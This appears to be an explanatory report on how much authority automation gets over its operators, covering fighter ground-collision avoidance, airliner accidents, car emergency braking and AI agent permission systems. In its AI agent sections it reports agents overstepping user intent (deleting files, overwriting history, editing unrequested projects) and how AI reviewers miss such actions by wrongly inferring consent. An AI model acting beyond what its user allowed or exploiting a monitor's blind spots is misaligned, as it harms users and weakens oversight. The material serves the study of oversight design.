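| Mixed | 5 |
| Always hard protection | 0 |

Drivers trusted the mixed system more than constant hard protection, although it allowed more crashes. The comparison included only hazards the systems could handle, which favours hard protection. The mixed system gives up some of hard protection's advantage in preventing crashes to let drivers use their own judgement when they have something to base it on.

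Whether the machine allows an override can also depend on the consequences. *Driver Interventions during Emergency Manoeuvres by Level-3 Automated Vehicles*, by Homma, Kuriyama and Kodaka, describes an earlier experiment in which interrupting the car's emergency manoeuvre reduced the risk of a collision when the next lane was empty and increased it when another vehicle was there. They suggest that the car should sometimes block the driver's intervention, for example when the driver steers towards another vehicle.

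This rule would allow the useful overrides and stop the dangerous ones, provided the car correctly detects whether the next lane is occupied. If a faulty sensor reports a vehicle that is not there, hard protection applies again and the driver cannot steer into the empty lane.

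## What do aircraft and cars that take control show in practice?

Systems that take control for a few seconds to prevent a collision have saved fighter pilots and roughly halved one common type of car crash. Systems that kept counteracting the pilots' inputs, because of an unintended command or a false sensor reading, contributed to the 1994 crash at Nagoya and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. In the 2002 collision over southern Germany, the automation could only advise the pilots, and one crew did the opposite.

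| System | What it sensed | Whom it informed | Who could stop it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-collision avoidance in fighters | The aircraft's path and the terrain ahead | The pilot, shortly before acting | The pilot | Pilots survived dives that would probably have killed them |
| TCAS over Germany, 2002 | The other aircraft's range and altitude | Both crews, but not the air traffic controller | Nobody needed to, as it only advised | A collision and 71 deaths |
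| Autopilot at Nagoya, 1994 | The aircraft's departure from a commanded climb | The crew, through a mode display | The crew, with the right procedure | A stall and 264 deaths |
| MCAS on the 737 MAX | The angle of the aircraft to the airflow, from one sensor | Nobody | The crew, by cutting power to the tail's trim motor | Two crashes and 346 deaths |
| Automatic emergency braking | The road ahead and the driver's braking | The driver, usually with a warning first | The driver, if quick enough | Fewer rear-end crashes and some needless braking |

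### Ground-collision avoidance in fighters

Inagaki gives the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a combat-aircraft system, as an example of level 6. It addresses *controlled flight into terrain*, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, says on its *Auto GCAS* page that such crashes cause 26% of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

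Two of the main causes leave the pilot unable to approve anything. In *spatial disorientation*, a pilot's senses mislead them about how the aircraft is moving, so a pilot in a dive may feel level. In hard turns, blood can drain from the brain until the pilot passes out. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) reports that the average blackout lasts 12 seconds and recovery takes another 15. A jet flying at 600 miles per hour covers about 4.5 miles in those 27 seconds.

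The software uses the aircraft's position, its performance and a digital map to predict whether it is about to hit the ground. Two chevrons on the pilot's head-up display move closer together as the danger grows. If the pilot does nothing, the computer rolls the wings level at the last moment, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and then returns control. The pilot can override it, or switch it off beforehand.

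The US Navy is adopting the same approach. NAVAIR's *Test squadrons prove ATAWS ready for legacy Hornet pilots* (2025) describes a system for older F/A-18s that gives visual and audible warnings and takes over only if the pilot does not respond. These aircraft have manual throttles, so the computer can level the wings and pull up but cannot add power. The newer Super Hornets have had a system that only warns. In a budget request, the Navy wrote that automatic recovery could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 accidents over two decades. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the Navy will begin installation.

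### Why the takeover comes so late

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, give the three rules that guided the design, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not interfere with the mission.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

Ranking collision avoidance last makes sense for Auto GCAS because pilots can switch the system off, and they will often do so if it annoys them. Suppose one version prevents 98% of ground collisions when it is on, but pilots disable it on a tenth of flights, while another prevents 90% and always stays on. If the risk is the same on every flight, the first prevents about 88% of collisions overall and the second prevents 90%.

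The designers therefore needed to know when a pilot would regard a recovery as premature. Earlier projects had defined this by height above the ground, but the Auto GCAS team used time. Test pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety so the team could tell whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended.

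The team used these flights to derive a *nuisance budget*, which is the time between the moment when pilots would no longer regard an automatic recovery as a nuisance and the last moment when the hardest possible pull-up would still clear the ground. The computer has to start the recovery within that time.

The machine can start this late only because it acts by itself, the advantage Inagaki and Sheridan identified for automatic braking. A warning would have to come earlier, so it would often sound when a fighter pilot was flying low on purpose.

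The Navy also used 16 of its 64 test flights with the older F/A-18s to check that the system would not give false warnings or start needless recoveries over desert and mountains.

### How many pilots has it saved?

By the latest official count, automatic ground collision avoidance has saved 15 people, 11 F-16s and three F-22s. *Software Saves Lives* (Cremedas, 2022) reports this count from the US Air Force Safety Center. Other totals differ mainly in date and in which aircraft they include. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, while Lockheed Martin's page gives 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli business still used the company's figures in December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), which reports that Israel's F-16s will get the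 system.

Every "save" involves a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Safety Center counts all three F-22s as saves, but Lockheed Martin counts only one, following an internal analysis by another safety office in the Department of Defense.

| Date | What happened | How the aircraft recovered | Does Lockheed Martin count it? |
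|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | A disoriented pilot descended towards the sea at 9,400 feet per minute | An alert sounded at 1,540 feet and the pilot recovered by hand | No |
| June 2020 | A disoriented pilot rolled past the vertical and dived at about 600 mph | The system pulled up, and the recovery ended about 2,600 feet above the ground | Yes |
| March 2021 | A pilot looking for another aircraft dived towards the sea at about 800 mph | The system pulled up, with 1,730 feet to spare | No |

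The F-22's version is simpler than the F-16's. It uses a minimum altitude that the pilot sets, so it can activate well above the ground, which makes it harder to tell afterwards whether the aircraft would have crashed. The 2016 event may well have been a save, but a warning was enough, so it isn't evidence that the machine needed to take over.

Even on the strictest count, the system has saved about a dozen people. In the clearest case, an F-16 student pilot in Arizona passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre. The computer started the recovery while the student was unconscious and could not have approved it. The student then woke up and pulled harder in the same direction. This count leaves out any harm from needless activations, so it does not measure the system's net benefit.

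### How fighter pilots came to trust it

The Air Force followed F-16 pilots' opinions of the system from 2015 to 2018. Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarises the results.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey responses | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Interviews | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Pilots who had experienced an activation | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |
| Trust | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high |

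In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, its errors caused uncertainty, and some units flew with it switched off. Technical explanations of the errors helped, as did an early case in which the system prevented a crash. By the third year, the system was part of pilots' training, and engineers were preparing a fix for a new kind of nuisance activation.

About two-thirds of the pilots in the third year had never experienced an activation, so their trust must have come mostly from other sources. Lyons attributes much of it to stories, especially a video of the system saving a student. Pilots also knew the recovery manoeuvre from triggering it in training. A squadron can learn from one pilot's emergency, and bad news presumably spreads the same way, whereas Itoh and colleagues' laboratory participants had to judge their automation by what they saw it do.

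The earlier interviews with 15 test pilots point to similar reasons. Lyons and colleagues found that avoiding false alarms mattered most to them. The pilots also valued the system's reliability and the chevrons. They valued, too, that the system flew the manoeuvre they had learned to fly themselves, which makes an unexpected action less confusing because it is what they would have done.

This study is the best evidence that operators can come to accept a machine that takes control in an emergency, because the pilots were judging a real system on which their lives might depend. Mark Ruddell, an engineer at the Safety Center, told Cremedas that pilots had gone from saying "I don't like the computer flying my airplane" to asking when they would get it. But the number of respondents fell by almost half over the three years, and those who remained may have been more favourable. The system also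 improved during that time, so the study cannot separate the effect of time from that of better engineering. Pilots could also switch the system off, which may have made it easier to accept.

### Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging near Überlingen in southern Germany. According to the German investigators' report, a Swiss controller working alone at two workstations noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, and the aircraft collided about half a minute later.

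TCAS had alerted both crews but not the controller, who repeated the instruction to descend without knowing that it contradicted the advisory. The investigators criticised international regulations on TCAS as incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization has since made clear that pilots should follow an advisory even if a controller says otherwise.

The collision is a good argument for letting the autopilot fly the advisory. The two TCAS units had coordinated their advice, so automatic responses would have sent the aircraft in opposite directions. Airbus later introduced an autopilot function that flies the advisory and that the pilot can disconnect.

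But the Boeing's crew did what an automatic system would have done, and still died. Coordinated advice works only if both aircraft follow it, so an airline that automates its own response still depends on other crews' decisions. Automatic response would also not prevent the false advisories in busy airspace that led Inagaki to leave the question open. Überlingen is stronger evidence for one clear rule about whose instruction prevails than for giving a machine the final say.

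### Nagoya and the Boeing 737 MAX

At Nagoya, the pilot was trying to land while the autopilot was carrying out an unintended command to climb away. The pilot pushed the control column, which moves the elevators on the tail, and the autopilot compensated by tilting the tail's much larger horizontal stabiliser to raise the nose. Inagaki explains that the computer treated the pilot's push as just a disturbance to cancel out, because it had no information about why the pilot was pushing.

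When the crew disconnected the autopilot, the stabiliser was still set to raise the nose. The engines then went to high power, the aircraft climbed steeply, and it stalled. Japan's investigators noted that Airbus had already recommended a modification that would disconnect the autopilot if the pilot pushed hard on the column in go-around mode. The airline had not yet installed it on that aircraft.

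MCAS also moved the stabiliser, but nobody had commanded it to. It relied on one of the aircraft's two sensors of the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On the Lion Air flight that crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS responded as if the nose were dangerously high and pushed it down. The captain could stop this with a thumb switch, but MCAS could start again five seconds after the captain released it. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who countered it less strongly, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

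Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and no cockpit message indicated that it was operating. The crew faced several other warnings caused by the same faulty sensor. MCAS was above level 7 on the ten-step scale because it did not report its actions.

Pilots could stop MCAS permanently by using two switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor. The day before the crash, another crew flying the same aircraft had the same fault, used the switches, and landed safely. An extra pilot who was travelling in the cockpit may have helped. The override worked, but a crew first had to recognise that a procedure they already knew applied to an unfamiliar problem.

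After the Lion Air crash, Boeing told airlines how to respond to such a fault, but this information was not enough to prevent a second accident. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew in the same situation used the switches to cut the power, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back by hand. The flight data suggest that they switched the power on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

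Boeing's redesign compares both sensors, allows MCAS to act only once for each high reading, and limits it so that pilots can always overcome it with the control column. Each change corrects a different weakness, so the accidents do not show which would have been enough to prevent them.

### What the aircraft cases have in common

These accidents cannot show how often automation helps or harms, because investigators write reports about crashes, not about the millions of flights on which an autopilot behaved as expected. The Air Force's list of saves is just as selective in the other direction. Comparing the 15 lives saved with the 610 lost at Nagoya and in the two MAX crashes therefore does not show that machines should have less authority.

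The accidents can still show how a design fails. Auto GCAS and the airliner systems responded very differently to pilots' instinctive movements. The F-16 student woke up and pulled back, which helped the recovery. At Nagoya, pushing the column made the autopilot work harder in the opposite direction. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped the electric motor from driving the nose down, but Boeing designed MCAS to bypass that cutoff. The pilots in both airliner cases had an override, but their instinctive movement did not operate it.

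The length of the intervention also matters. Auto GCAS acts for a few seconds and then returns control whatever the pilot does. The Nagoya autopilot and MCAS kept acting for as long as the mistaken command or reading lasted, so a small error had time to grow. A high level of automation is therefore easier to defend for one short action than for one the machine can repeat indefinitely.

Finally, Auto GCAS intervenes only when the pilot would otherwise almost certainly die. If its prediction is right, even a rough recovery is better than none. MCAS could activate during an ordinary climb, when doing nothing would have been safe. In the notation used earlier, the loss *L* from failing to act was very large in the F-16 student's dive and zero on the Lion Air flight, where the sensor indicated a danger that did not exist.

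### Automatic emergency braking

Cars provide the large samples that aviation lacks. A typical automatic braking system warns the driver of an obstacle, then brakes if the driver doesn't respond in time. In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without such systems.

| System | Hitting the vehicle in front | Being hit from behind |
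|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 27% fewer crashes | 13% fewer |
| Automatic braking at low speeds | 43% fewer | 12% fewer |
| Warning and automatic braking | 50% fewer | 20% more |

The first column agrees with Inagaki and Sheridan's prediction that acting prevents more of these crashes than warning does. If the warning-only and combined systems were equally good at detecting danger, the figures would imply that drivers responded well enough to a little over half of the warnings. This estimate is rough because the systems came from different manufacturers. Buyers who paid extra for safety equipment may also have been more careful drivers.

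The second column supports another of Inagaki and Sheridan's points, that sudden braking can cause the vehicle behind to crash. This harm seems much smaller than the benefit, because cars are hit from behind about as often as they hit the car in front. But some of the people harmed are in other cars and never chose the system.

More recent data show that the benefit has lasted. In 2025, a partnership of carmakers and the US government reported a 46% reduction in front-to-rear crashes for cars from model years 2015 to 2017, and 52% for those from 2021 to 2023.

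False activations are a problem, but they are hard to measure. In 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after drivers complained that their cars had braked with nothing in the way. The rate can't be reliably estimated from complaints, because many drivers never report needless braking and some who complain may have missed a real hazard.

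Drivers nevertheless seem to accept automatic braking. When the Insurance Institute's researchers checked cars brought to dealers for service, they found the collision-prevention system switched on in 93% of them, but lane-keeping systems in only about half. This fits the simulator finding that people mind automatic braking less than interference with their steering. However, a system being on does not necessarily mean the owner likes it, since many systems turn on automatically whenever the car starts, and some owners may not know they have one.

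NHTSA issued a rule in April 2024 that requires automatic braking on new cars and light trucks from September 2029. Cars must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and must detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. The rule also tests for false activations, for example by driving the car over a steel plate. The carmakers' main US trade association challenged the rule in court in January 2025, after arguing that the required performance was not practicable with available technology.

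The rule goes well beyond what regulators once thought wise. Japanese officials were so cautious about letting cars take over from drivers that early automatic braking there was designed to reduce the damage from a collision rather than prevent it.

### Would drivers rely on it too much?

The Japanese authorities feared that if a car performed every safety action automatically, drivers would stop paying attention to the traffic. Inagaki found the concern reasonable but too vague, because it treated two different mistakes as one. *Overtrust* is wrongly judging the system to be trustworthy, and *overreliance* is wrongly deciding to depend on it as a result. A driver who believes that the brakes will always work but still watches the road is overtrusting the system without over-relying on it.

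Overtrust can concern any of three of the bases that Lee and Moray distinguished:

- **Performance.** The system has handled everything so far, so the driver assumes it can handle whatever comes next.
- **Process.** The driver has not read the manual and thinks it unnecessary to know how the system works.
- **Purpose.** The driver does not understand what the system is doing but assumes that it must have a good reason.

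How easily drivers overtrust a system also depends on how often they see it working. In Inagaki's account, whether they then over-rely on it depends on what they could gain and whether they would have time to step in.

| Question | Adaptive cruise control | Automatic emergency braking |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the driver see it work? | Every day | Rarely, if ever |
| What could the driver gain by relying on it? | Rest, or attention to spare for finding the way | Almost nothing in the few seconds it acts |
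| Could the driver step in if it went wrong? | Usually | Hardly ever |

Adaptive cruise control therefore seems more likely than emergency braking to produce overreliance. Drivers see it handle hundreds of ordinary situations and may expect it to handle one that only looks similar. Inagaki accepts that drivers may trust emergency braking without evidence, but doubts that they would risk their lives by turning to something else when they could gain so little and could not correct a failure.

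This argument is a good answer to the idea that a driver will see a collision coming and sit back, but it is less convincing about what drivers do before the emergency. A driver who reads messages throughout a journey, assuming the car will brake if necessary, benefits for the whole journey. The driver need not feel reckless either, because someone who overtrusts the brakes will underestimate the risk.

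Lyons and colleagues raise the same possibility for fighters. A pilot who believes Auto GCAS will always prevent a crash might fly more aggressively and use the system as a combat tool. The chevrons could help the pilot do this by showing exactly how close the ground is. The system acts only in the last seconds, but the pilot could gain an advantage well before then. They present this as a risk and do not report that pilots were doing it.

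The crash figures for cars come from ordinary drivers, so they already include the effect of any inattention that automatic braking encouraged. Cars with the system still had half as many front-to-rear crashes as cars without it, so any such inattention did not cancel the benefit. The system is also more effective in newer cars, which is reassuring, although better sensors could hide some growth in carelessness. Inattentive drivers might still have more crashes of other kinds, such as leaving the road on a bend, which a comparison of front-to-rear crashes would miss.

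Weakening automatic braking to keep drivers alert also allows some collisions that earlier braking would have prevented, because a system that only reduces damage starts braking later. To justify that, a regulator would need evidence that stronger braking makes drivers careless enough to cause more harm than it prevents. The front-to-rear crash figures suggest the opposite.

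## How is the choice made for AI agents that act on a user's behalf?

At first, developers of AI agents mostly asked users to approve actions one at a time. In 2026, several began using a second AI model to make this decision, which allows most actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. They made the change partly because users were approving almost everything.

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files, browse the web, send messages or spend money. A coding agent told to fix a bug might read the code, change several files and run tests, choosing each step itself. At any step it can wait for permission, or act and leave a record. The chemical plant's designers had the same choice with valve 12, but an agent's situation differs in several ways.

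Most of an agent's actions are not urgent. If an agent waits ten minutes for permission to delete a file, the user usually loses only those ten minutes. The main reason to let an agent act first is therefore to spare the user's attention rather than to save time, because an agent that asks a hundred questions a day saves its user little work.

Users can also undo many of an agent's actions. Programmers use version control, which keeps earlier copies of their files, so they can reverse a bad edit in seconds. In a February 2026 study of agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, according to a summary by the software company Cosmic. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would still take four irreversible ones, such as sending an email or leaking a password.

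Finally, an agent's possible actions are open-ended. Auto GCAS flies one kind of recovery, whereas an agent with access to a command line can do almost anything its user could do on that computer. Nobody can list all these actions beforehand and assign each a level of automation, so someone or something has to judge them as they arise. The agent may do some of this itself by deciding when to ask the user.

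### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's level by the role it leaves to the user.

| User's role | How the work is divided | Closest arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and leads; the agent helps when called on, or makes a suggestion and waits | Ask first, or the lower levels that only suggest |
| Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time | Sharing and trading control |
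| Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and seeks the user's preferences and feedback | Act and report between consultations |
| Approver | The agent works alone unless it is stuck or about to do something consequential | Ask first for consequential actions, act and report for the rest |
| Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read a log and press an emergency off switch | Act and report, or higher |

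The roles match Sheridan and Verplank's scale only loosely, because each role describes a whole task and the scale describes a single action. "Ask first" therefore appears near both ends of the table, for an operator who approves everything the agent proposes and for an approver who may see one action in a hundred. The consultant role has no real equivalent on the scale, because the agent asks what the user would like, not whether it may proceed.

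No role corresponds to the veto window. An observer can stop the agent with the off switch, but this ends all its work, so it is a poor way to object to a single action, such as sending an email.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A designer can have a very capable agent consult its user at every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. They suggest that an outside body could certify the highest level at which an agent operates. But they point out that an agent that can earn money once a user clicks "approve" may be about as risky as one that can earn it alone. Requiring approval makes an agent safer only to the extent that the approver pays attention, and they leave open how to prevent meaningless approvals.

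### How often users say yes

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%.

Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before starting a task. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a plan gives people more to disagree with, including matters of taste. Still, they suggest that people will object when they think a proposal is worth reading.

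Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. Developers call the underlying problem *approval fatigue*, in which people who see too many requests stop reading them. Gomes and McPeak make the same argument about the coding tool Cursor in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, writing that asking too often "creates its own safety problem".

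Users' habits also change with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports from the February study that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with experience of roughly 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* describes this as a deliberate move from approving to monitoring, which is how the British railway signallers work. That may be right, but the interruption rates would probably differ even without a deliberate change, because someone who approves each step has less need to interrupt. The rates also do not measure whether experienced users interrupt at the right moments.

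Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands at permission prompts, using 1,053 paid testers who did not know the study's purpose. Partway through a coding session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An AI reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

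Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had nothing to lose if a file was destroyed. A programmer protecting months of work would probably do better. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because the stakes were equally low throughout. It is also consistent with the simulated nuclear control room, where students missed gauge changes.

### Letting a second model decide

In August 2026, Anthropic made the AI reviewer the default for most individual and team subscribers to Claude Code. Anthropic describes three groups of actions:

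1. Reading and searching files goes ahead without review, because it changes nothing.
2. So does editing files inside the project, because the user can check and reverse the edits through version control.
3. The reviewer examines most other actions, such as running commands, fetching web pages and changing files elsewhere on the computer.

The reviewer compares each action in the third group with what the user asked for. If the reviewer blocks an action, Claude Code usually looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

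From the user's perspective, the agent mostly acts first and reports afterwards, with asking first as a fallback. The ten-step scale covers only a human and a machine, so it can't describe an arrangement in which a second machine can veto the agent's actions.

The reviewer sometimes blocks harmless actions and allows dangerous ones. In a test reported before the change of default, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, the reviewer would block about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones in every 10,000, so most of its blocks would be mistakes. Needless blocks matter much less here than they would in an aircraft, because the agent usually has to make only one more attempt.

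In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The pilots in Olson and Sarter's simulator had a related problem, because they agreed to something without knowing all that it included. An agent's user may never learn that the reviewer interpreted their words as consent.

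Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the AI reviewer. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison is still useful because it comes from real projects, where mistakes could harm users.

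OpenAI has made a similar change to its coding agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with automatic review than in manual mode. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer should block, among other things, destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage.

Anthropic's evidence supports the conclusion that its reviewer is better than the checking most people do, but Anthropic does not present it as better than a careful person. It calls the 17% miss rate arguably a step backwards for anyone who actually checks every action, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

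### Rules that users write in advance

Users of AI agents can approve or forbid actions in advance by setting standing rules, such as never letting the agent delete anything. Inagaki proposed this kind of advance approval or refusal for operators. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether such rules protect people better than approving each action.

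In the experiment, 113 people who did not work in software each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them. The *overreach* actions included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading private messages and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

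One group approved every action. For the second group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Approving every action | Review by a model | Users' own rules |
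|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach actions let through | 40% | 46% | 60% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules worked worst, mainly because people didn't decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then usually said yes when the assistant asked. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. All the attempts to read private information were overreach, so "never" would have stopped them without blocking any legitimate ones, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

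The experiment does not show why people with rules approved more. Perhaps setting a rule made them feel they had already taken care of safety. Participants who chose "never" also saw fewer prompts, which could raise the approval rate among the remaining participants. But that cannot explain the whole result, because the 60% includes everyone in the group, whichever rules they chose.

People in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, including the group that let the most through.

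Yan's result for model review looks much worse than Anthropic's, but Yan's model left the decision to a person, whereas Claude Code's reviewer can block an action itself. Yan's model flagged every overreach action, and the person often approved it anyway. A model that detects danger well may therefore offer little protection if it can only ask a user who tends to say yes.

Some of the overreach in Yan's study was fairly harmless. Of the participants who saw a request to call the airport and confirm the flight, between 84% and 100% approved it, and many people would be glad of the call. No real money or data was at stake. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, the rules were reliably worse than approving every action, but not reliably worse than model review. Yan recruited some of the rule-setting participants after the main random assignment had ended, although the result was similar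 without them.

For actions that can be undone, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, followed by a chance to reverse the action. This would apply the veto window to AI agents. Since few actions are urgent, the countdown could last minutes instead of seconds, which would remove one of the main objections to a veto in a cockpit. However, the agent would still treat silence as consent, even when the user is silent only because they are away.

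### Asking only about risky actions

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, studied an agent that asked the user only when it was about to reveal something private. In the study, 450 people supplied real personal information, including some they did not want others to know. An agent then spoke for each participant in a group chat with simulated colleagues or relatives.

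With *no autonomy*, the agent asked first, and the person approved or edited every message. With *full autonomy*, the agent sent every message itself while the person watched. With *risk-contingent autonomy*, the agent sent messages itself unless a second model detected sensitive information, in which case it waited for approval. The researchers also varied whether the agent could use all of the person's information, only what the person was willing to share, or none.

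Giving the agent all the information increased people's concern about privacy and reduced their trust, but both effects were much smaller under risk-contingent autonomy. Compared with people who approved every message, those with the risk-contingent agent were less worried about privacy and trusted the agent more. They also felt more in control, though they controlled fewer messages. Statistical modelling suggested that this sense of control accounted for much of the benefit. Privacy concern, trust and willingness to use the agent did not differ significantly between full autonomy and no autonomy.

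Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant requests tire people and shift responsibility onto them, while an occasional, well-justified request gives them something useful to do. Forced handoffs, by contrast, left the US Army aviators with a poorer understanding. The difference may be that the agent gave control back when people most wanted it.

The risk-contingent agent's users were also slightly more likely to recognise that it had revealed something private (68%, compared with 62% of those who approved every message and 58% of those who only watched). If these figures describe the people whose agents had all their information, about 50 in each condition, the gap between 68% and 62% is three people, too few to conclude that asking less often makes people check better. In Yan's experiment, participants who saw 10 prompts instead of 18 let slightly more through. Better evidence for fatigue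 comes from Anthropic's testers, who saw 50 prompts or more.

The arrangement depends on the detector, which almost never raised a false alarm but missed about 16% of the messages that contained sensitive information. People who experienced a missed warning generally trusted the agent less, as Itoh and colleagues would have predicted. But users can lose trust only after they notice a miss, and in a real chat they might not notice until a colleague replies.

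### Undoing an action and finding out what happened

Programmers have used agents longer than most people, and their permission habits vary more than a 97% approval rate suggests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a later survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

| Response to permission requests | Share of 107 respondents |
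|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |

These figures are self-reported, so people are probably less careful than they suggest. One interviewee said that reviewing every request defeats the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another, who had three hours to deliver some work, had read none of it.

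Almost all respondents were more willing to let an agent read files than to grant it other permissions. But 69.2% were less willing to let it delete files, 56.1% would never give it full administrative rights, and 61.7% would never give it access to sensitive data.

The choice depends largely on whether users could repair the damage. One interviewee relied on backups and version control to make mistakes recoverable, and preferred to do any necessary deletion personally. Salerno and colleagues point out that deleting an easily restored file is very different from making a permanent change to the system, even though a prompt may present both in the same way. They recommend that prompts state whether and how the user can reverse the action, and that irreversible actions carry stronger warnings.

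The practitioners also wanted to reconstruct what an agent had done. Of them, 57.9% asked for lasting records or audit logs, and 45.8% wanted to see more clearly which resources the agent had accessed. One interviewee found it hard to understand the work from the final result alone. Another had seen the agent's account of its reasoning disappear once the answer was ready. In the earlier calculation for act and report, a good record makes a reversal more likely, and backups make the reversal more effective.

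But a log helps only if somebody reads it. In the same survey, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes skip or cut short their review of the agent's reasoning because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information. Salerno and colleagues therefore want tools to pick out the important actions and the resources the agent touched, instead of showing more information.

Even a complete set of permissions can allow actions the user didn't intend. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. The agent had permission to edit every file it touched, so no approval prompt would have appeared. Rules about types of action can't easily prevent this, because the same edit would have been welcome in the right project.

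Salerno and colleagues also warn developers against treating repeated approvals as a preference. Users may approve requests because they are tired, and a tool that learns from past clicks could treat those approvals as preferences. Their sample came largely from professional contacts and online communities, which may over-represent people with strong opinions about permissions.

### When the agent decides whether to ask

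An agent can also stop on its own. On the most complex tasks in the February study, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to Resilient Cyber. Asking for clarification is not quite the same as asking for permission, but both require the agent to judge whether the user's answer is worth the interruption.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this choice as a game between the agent and the human. At each step, the agent has an action ready and chooses whether to *act* or *ask*, while the human simultaneously chooses whether to *trust* or *oversee*. The human can replace the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human oversees, so safety depends on the agent's willingness to ask.

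In the version that Overman and Bayati test, both players receive the same payoff. They lose *P* if an unsafe action goes ahead, *A* whenever the agent asks, and *H* whenever the human oversees. For a single step, let *w* be the chance that the proposed action is unsafe, and assume that oversight always corrects an unsafe action. The expected payoffs are then:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
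|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | −*w·P* | −*w·P* − *H* |
| Agent asks | −*w·P* − *A* | −*A* − *H* |
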